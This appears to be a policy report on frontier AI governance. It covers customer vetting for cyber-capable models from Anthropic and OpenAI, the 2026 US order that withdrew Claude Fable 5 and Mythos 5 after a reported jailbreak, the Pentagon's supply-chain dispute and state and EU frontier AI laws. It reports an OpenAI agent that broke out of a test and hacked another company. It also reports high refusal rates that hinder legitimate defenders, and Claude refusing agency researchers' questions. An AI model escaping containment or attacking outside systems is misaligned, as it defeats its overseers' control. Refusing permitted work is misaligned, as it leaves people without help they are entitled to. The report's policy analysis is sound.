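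The scheme became more important with GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to release the model widely but give its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue. The testers included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name them.

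By late November, OpenAI's help page described narrower access than that plan suggests. Blue users had Astra with the same safeguards as the general public, unless their organisation also had Red approval. Getting fewer refusals from the later GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released that month, required a separate approval in addition to Red.

OpenAI also sorts customers by risk when they have not applied for special access. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, and OpenAI monitors for patterns across conversations. The announcement does not explain what makes an account higher risk.

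### When someone else sells the access

In the lease example, Anthropic has a contract with the software firm and may know nothing about the law offices the firm serves. If anyone checks who those offices are, it will have to be the software firm, which has a financial incentive to accept them as customers.

Both providers restrict what customers in the vetted tiers can pass on. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access or building it into products for outsiders, and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. A security firm can seek approval to work for clients if its own staff operate Claude and review everything the client receives. It can also apply to offer a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products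 that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Under these restrictions, a provider can still offer a dangerous model to more people in a limited form. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available inside Claude Security, the company's tool for scanning code, and would soon be in partners' tools. Users of these tools get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, which is harder to abuse than an unrestricted conversation with the model.

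Cloud hosts complicate monitoring customers more than vetting them. A company that buys Claude through Google Cloud, Microsoft or Claude Platform on AWS has to link its cloud account to an Anthropic account, and Anthropic decides whether to approve its application. On one of Google's services, the customer must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model and Anthropic never sees the prompts. The verification programme normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic says Bedrock does not support. For now, only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there, so the Bedrock customers with the fewest safeguards on the model are also those whose requests are exempt from being kept. Anthropic presumably trusts the customers it exempts, but it is relying on that trust instead of monitoring them.

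OpenAI sells some Daybreak access through Bedrock too, though the Bedrock identifiers on its help page cover only GPT-5.6 models and not Astra.

### How well the restrictions hold

The most useful evidence would be how many barred users get through and how many legitimate users the checks turn away. When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, it admitted that barred companies were getting in, but didn't say how many there were or how many it removed. Its identity page lists reasons for bans but gives no counts. In November OpenAI reported more attempts at misuse, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, but also gave no figures. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because a provider that gets better at detecting misuse will also report more of it.

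OpenAI publishes numbers on refusals, all from its own tests. One set used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has classifiers and later review to catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration of why providers need suspensions as well as refusals.

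Another OpenAI test measured how often models would help with advanced requests such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On this test, Red provides almost all of the extra help and Blue very little. The results show that OpenAI can separate the tiers, but not whether it has admitted the right people, because the test varies the model and not the person asking. Someone who stole a Red account, or obtained one by deception, could expect much the same help as an honest tester. Security therefore depends heavily on the vetting and on how well customers protect their accounts. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals are in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard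 USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, although many of them may have only Blue.

### The cost to privacy and to honest users

Customer verification creates records about people who have done nothing wrong. Persona holds the identity documents and selfies of Claude users. Anthropic decides how long to keep them and can look at them when necessary, for example during an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data, but both companies may have to hand it over in response to valid legal process. When the checks began in April 2026, TechRadar reported worries that the data might be used for other purposes, and Anthropic denied this.

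Monitoring also exposes what customers type. Mythos models require 30 days of data retention by default, which may be a problem for a hospital or law office with duties of confidentiality. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run its automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This should ease much of the conflict if it works, but the system was not yet generally available in late November.

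The refusals affect defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In August, many defenders already faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue disadvantage them against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. Their case is strongest for tasks that an open-weight model can already do, because refusing those tasks mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules.

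Users outside the United States face some further disadvantages. When Glasswing expanded, its new members came from a little over 15 countries, so most of the world's power and water companies had no partner in their own country, although Anthropic intends to extend it further. A European firm that tests electricity grids and wants Specialized Access has to accept a review involving the US government. This gives a foreign government a say in how the firm protects its own country's infrastructure, though the review may be reasonable for a tool that could shut down a grid.

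The ownership rule is the bluntest of these measures. The Berlin software firm could verify every employee, accept full monitoring and have no record of misuse, and Anthropic would still bar it because of who holds its shares. It could regain access only by changing its owners. Anthropic would answer that, however honest the firm is, Chinese law could compel its parent company to cooperate regardless of what the employees wanted. That argument is serious when the firm works on military software but much weaker when it reviews leases. The firm can also use another provider's models. Free Malaysia Today credits the absence of American products from China with spurring the growth of domestic models from companies such as Alibaba.

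## Can a government withdraw a model by an order to one company?

The Berlin firm lost access to Claude because of Anthropic's own rule. On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed a much broader one, ordering Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Less than five hours later, no customers, including Americans, could use either model.

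A government can therefore withdraw a model by an order to one company, at least if the model is hosted and the company is domestic. It is much less clear whether this order was lawful, and there is little evidence that it made anyone safer.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public with its safety classifiers and Mythos only to vetted defenders. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company also claims it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

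*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

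Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat they did not describe. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

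The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its identity checks applied only to some users and could not have covered people who reach Claude through someone else's product, such as a Canadian paralegal using the lease tool.

Lutnick had asked Anthropic to block one kind of user, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Yahoo responded similarly to an order about French users, removing Nazi memorabilia from its auctions for everyone. Lutnick may not have minded the wider shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted to block Fable for Americans too, and chose export rules knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The 1 p.m. demand supports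 this reading because it did not distinguish between Americans and foreigners.

The letter went only to Anthropic, but Fable also became unavailable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Anthropic later had to re-enable it there. Pressure on the provider can therefore cut off access to a hosted model even when it runs on other companies' machines.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials and Anthropic describe the same discovery very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a post in which David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises the administration, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities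 of Anthropic's more advanced model.

According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable found vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5.

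Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. She thought the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions that normal defenders would ask.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That centre had by then tested Fable's original and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two positions are consistent only if Commerce was worried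 less about the existing safeguards than about what Fable could do if they failed.

It would be reasonable to worry that a jailbreak could expose the abilities of Mythos, which lie behind Fable's classifiers. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. But on the evidence so far, Amazon's researchers had not found one. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreigner who lost access to Fable could have done everything in Amazon's report with Kimi. In that case the order does not meet Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper must be able to prevent misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives wrongdoers have.

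### Is using a hosted model an export?

An export control is a legal limit on passing a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals without a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which is why the order applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff in San Francisco.

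Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although those departments review licence applications.

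*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is a poor basis for a ban on all foreigners, since many of them, such as a Canadian lawyer, are unlikely to pass the item to those users. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

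A larger difficulty is identifying what Anthropic exports when someone abroad types a question into Fable. It might be the weights, the answer, or access to the running model.

As Rozenshtein points out, weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as controlled technology, but they never leave the servers. A control on weights would therefore apply to foreign engineers at Anthropic but to almost none of its customers.

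The theory that a model's answers are controlled technology is more promising. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, so an answer containing working attack code might count. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, objects that Lutnick's letter required a licence for the two models, not for particular answers. Lutnick also did not name any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

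The government's past statements weaken the case that export controls cover remote access to a model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the Commerce Department already had that power.

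The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, using the model becomes hard to distinguish from receiving it. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary programs. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good, but it would be weaker if distillation proved cheap and reliable.

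Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised a free-speech problem, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Rozenshtein is less critical and thinks there was at least a plausible framework for the order.

No court has settled the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the directive. It dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government ended the control before a judge ruled, so it can still use the same legal theory against another company.

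### What Anthropic did to get the models back

Some early reports wrongly said the models returned on 18 June. Talks had reached an impasse on 16 June, and the two sides were still working on a deal on the evening of 18 June, as Herrera and Nolan describe.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Vetted partners |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
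| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The general public worldwide | US organisations, with talks continuing on other partners |

It was hard to know what would satisfy the government. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could get round, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. An official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said instead that the model should stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which Anthropic could have done little about.

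Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers doing routine coding. On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to lend staff to work alongside the testers. It promised to report serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The scale would cover how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing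 tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first of these.

Anthropic presented these promises as its own commitments, and they are not terms of a licence. Lutnick, however, wrote in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Congress had passed no law requiring approval for models.

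### Users outside the United States

Anthropic already refused to serve China, so the foreigners who newly lost access were mostly in allied and neutral countries. The letter treated them all alike. Mythos returned on 26 June, but only for organisations in the United States. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its international partners, some of which had been using an earlier Mythos model to find security flaws in their own systems.

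The government was influencing which organisations would get Mythos before it sent any letter. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that Anthropic gave officials the names of 111 organisations due to get the model, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved them. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic confirmed that Anthropic had cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked it to. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied that the suspicion had any basis. The additions damaged Washington's trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

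American companies with foreign staff were also affected. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to find every internal tool that might call the models, directly or indirectly, and to check which foreign employees could use it. If the lease tool had run on Fable, the software firm could have switched it to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available. The firm would then have had to test the tool again and consider whether the replacement might also become unavailable.

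### Recklessness or an arbitrary licence

Officials blame Anthropic for the shutdown. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" led to the controls. Another told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway.

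People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything and claim that officials gave it no details. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company replied that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch within 15 minutes. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people with an interest in the dispute, and there is no good way to tell which are true. But if the company had only 90 minutes and no description of the threat, it could not have fixed the problem in time and could comply only by taking the models down.

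The officials' case still has some force. Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, then released one to the public behind safeguards it knew were imperfect. It has little ground to complain that the government took its warnings seriously.

Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has the same weakness, and that no provider could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall one. The government did not apply the standard to anyone else. An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This threshold would be workable if it were written down, but it has not been.

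One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Transformer accepts that dangerous models may need government oversight, but calls this the worst version of it because it came after release and wasn't based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to the government making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not mean more national security.

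This objection holds even if officials were right about the jailbreak, because another provider could not have learned from Lutnick's letter what would get its own model withdrawn.

### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Arbitrary power is most worrying when officials have a grudge, and this administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. Sacks denied that the export order was related to that fight, according to Fortune (2026), but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic from its building.

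The dispute was over a contract. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label that bars defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department. Herrera and Nolan report that no American business had received it before.

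Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
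| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it followed from the failed contract talks |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

According to the headline of Kelley (2026), the California judge called the designation "illegal and baseless". The Washington majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that lives might be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations.

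The majority also held that the government did not have to show bad intent. The statute covers anyone who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority read this to include a company that trains its model to decline certain tasks. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Hegseth skipped steps the statute requires before a designation, but the majority treated this as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

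Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) suggests that the reasoning could reach much further. Its example is a cloud company that might become a supply chain risk by warning that it will cut off a government customer that doesn't pay its bills.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not ruled on it by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

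The episode shows that the government can badly hurt a provider for declining to remove a restriction on its model. It does not prove that the government punished Anthropic for its views, because one court found unlawful punishment and another found an ordinary procurement decision. The usual argument for provider accountability is that a company with contracts, staff and a planned share sale is easy to press into refusing dangerous customers. The same pressures can easily make it serve customers it would rather refuse, including the government.

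### Voluntary vetting, with a threat behind it

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. The government and the developer would then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the scheme's first test case.

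The scheme looks less voluntary after what happened to Fable, because a company that declines to take part risks compulsory limits on its model. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model that did not follow the executive order's path.

On 26 June, the day Mythos returned to American organisations, OpenAI announced that it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It said it had told the government who the partners were, and called the limited release a "short-term step" towards broader release in the following weeks. Mayer Brown quotes this statement without naming the company.

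The public record contains one order and one request from the US government to hold back frontier models. Both date from the same month, and the order lasted 18 days. This is too little to show that the government now does so regularly. Anthropic has since released several newer versions of Fable. The limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions came from OpenAI's own plan, although the US government was among the model's early testers. There could be unreported cases, because a company that quietly delays a model after a phone call from the government may never announce it.

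The evidence is better that officials have gained a say over individual customers. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations and asked for one company's removal, and OpenAI shared the names of its first partners for GPT-5.6. Anthropic now works with the government to review every application for its highest cyber tier. This fits the argument for provider accountability better than the shutdown did, because it can exclude one customer without excluding everyone. But it happens mostly in private, and a foreign electricity company left off the list may never find out who objected.

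### Who should be able to block a model?

Almost nobody in this dispute objects to the government having some power to stop a release. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that presents "unacceptable risks", based on an outside assessment and with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic complained that the June order had neither a transparent process nor a basis in technical facts.

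Under Anthropic's draft bill, blocking a model would require a federal judge, so an official could not do it alone. This need not cause a long delay in an emergency, because federal judges can already issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. By comparison, Lutnick's letter came the day after Jassy's call.

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a different fear. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked another company, DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports. The bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency order frontier laboratories to install the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to a CyberScoop opinion piece that doubts the problem is so simple to fix.

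Anthropic has shown that a provider can shut down a hosted model in an evening when the model is behaving normally. The bill could add more where a system is acting on its own and the company has no quick way to stop it. But a shutdown mechanism does not establish who may order a shutdown or on what evidence, and rules on those two points were the main things missing in June.

A judge would help with both, but only as far as the statute allows. In the Pentagon cases, two courts considered the same events, and the different outcomes depended largely on whether Congress had written "adversary" or "any person". A law that allowed a judge to block any model with "unacceptable risks" would leave the parties to argue nearly everything in court, possibly in a single evening, with the government holding most of the secret evidence.

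## What do frontier AI laws require of providers, and how large are the penalties?

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the department used export rules. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws. The state laws mainly require providers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million in New York. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also have a model restricted or recalled, and can fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

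### Which providers the laws cover

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of companies under common control, which makes it hard to get below $500 million by dividing a business into subsidiaries.

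Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report on each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with almost no revenue could spend $2 billion on training and ignore the reporting duties without owing a penalty.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the act originally required a model to have cost at least $100 million in compute, and it also covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Illinois' SB 315 also uses California's compute threshold.

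The EU's AI Act covers many more models than the American laws do. Its basic duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The provider can try to rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Unless the provider succeeds, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would face the stricter European rules but none of the American ones.

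Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for any of these numbers. The Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have done so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A distilled model can have much of a larger model's ability and still fall below the threshold. As more models pass the threshold, the revenue test partly protects small companies, but it doesn't bring capable models below the threshold under the law. The Commission can change its threshold itself, whereas California's Department of Technology can only make annual recommendations to the legislature.

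### What California requires

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework explains how the company handles catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

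- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A forged lease falls far short of this threshold. Helping a human hacker doesn't seem to meet it either, because the cyberattack category covers only what the model does without meaningful oversight. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have built their vetted tiers to control this kind of help.

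The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds to dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The state does not prescribe the content of these policies, so a company could choose a very high threshold for danger and still have a compliant framework, although everyone could read it. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

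A company must publish a transparency report for each new model by the day of release. The report covers the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

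Providers also use frontier models internally, often before customers have access. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. California counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore probably not have to report a theft until someone was hurt, and by then the thieves could be running the model on their own servers.

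Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, aggregated information about incidents. It may share individual incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

The state can learn about problems from employees as well as from the company. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer who works on something else and discovers the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

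Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty under SB 53. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not let the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services delay a release or withdraw a model.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York came closer to controlling releases. The RAISE Act, as passed by its legislature in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with the governor removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The final law resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of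 Financial Services.

Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028. These address a weakness in California's scheme, where the company writes its own framework and is the main source of evidence about whether it complied. But an audit adds little if the auditor is incompetent or depends on the company's goodwill. California's AB 1405 creates a state registry where AI auditors enrol and people can report misconduct. The registry makes auditors easier to identify, but it cannot make the companies they audit safer unless someone acts on the auditors' findings.

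California may add more requirements. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), State Senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the spending and undergo independent verification. Spending is easy to measure, but a quota would give companies an incentive to relabel ordinary product work as safety research.

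### What the EU requires, and what the Commission can do

Article 53 of the AI Act sets the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation about training and testing for regulators. They must also give companies that build on their models, such as the software firm in the lease example, enough information to understand what the models can do and to meet their own duties. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. All providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 54, most providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it.

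Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion

EU law differs most from California's SB 53 in its duty to mitigate risk. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own plan, whereas the EU can find a provider in breach because its plan was inadequate. If a model were so good at hacking that only vetted customers could safely use it, a provider that offered it to everyone might breach this duty even if it had disclosed everything.

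The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to Maldonado, the code narrows systemic risk to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also sets some deadlines that the Act leaves open, such as five days for signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach like the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt.

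The Commission enforces these duties, and Articles 91 to 93 give it three powers:

1. Under Article 91 it can send a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risk. The provider may have to give access through an API or by other technical means, including source code.
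3. Under Article 93 it can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses one of these requests, breaches the underlying duties, gives a misleading answer or refuses to allow an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

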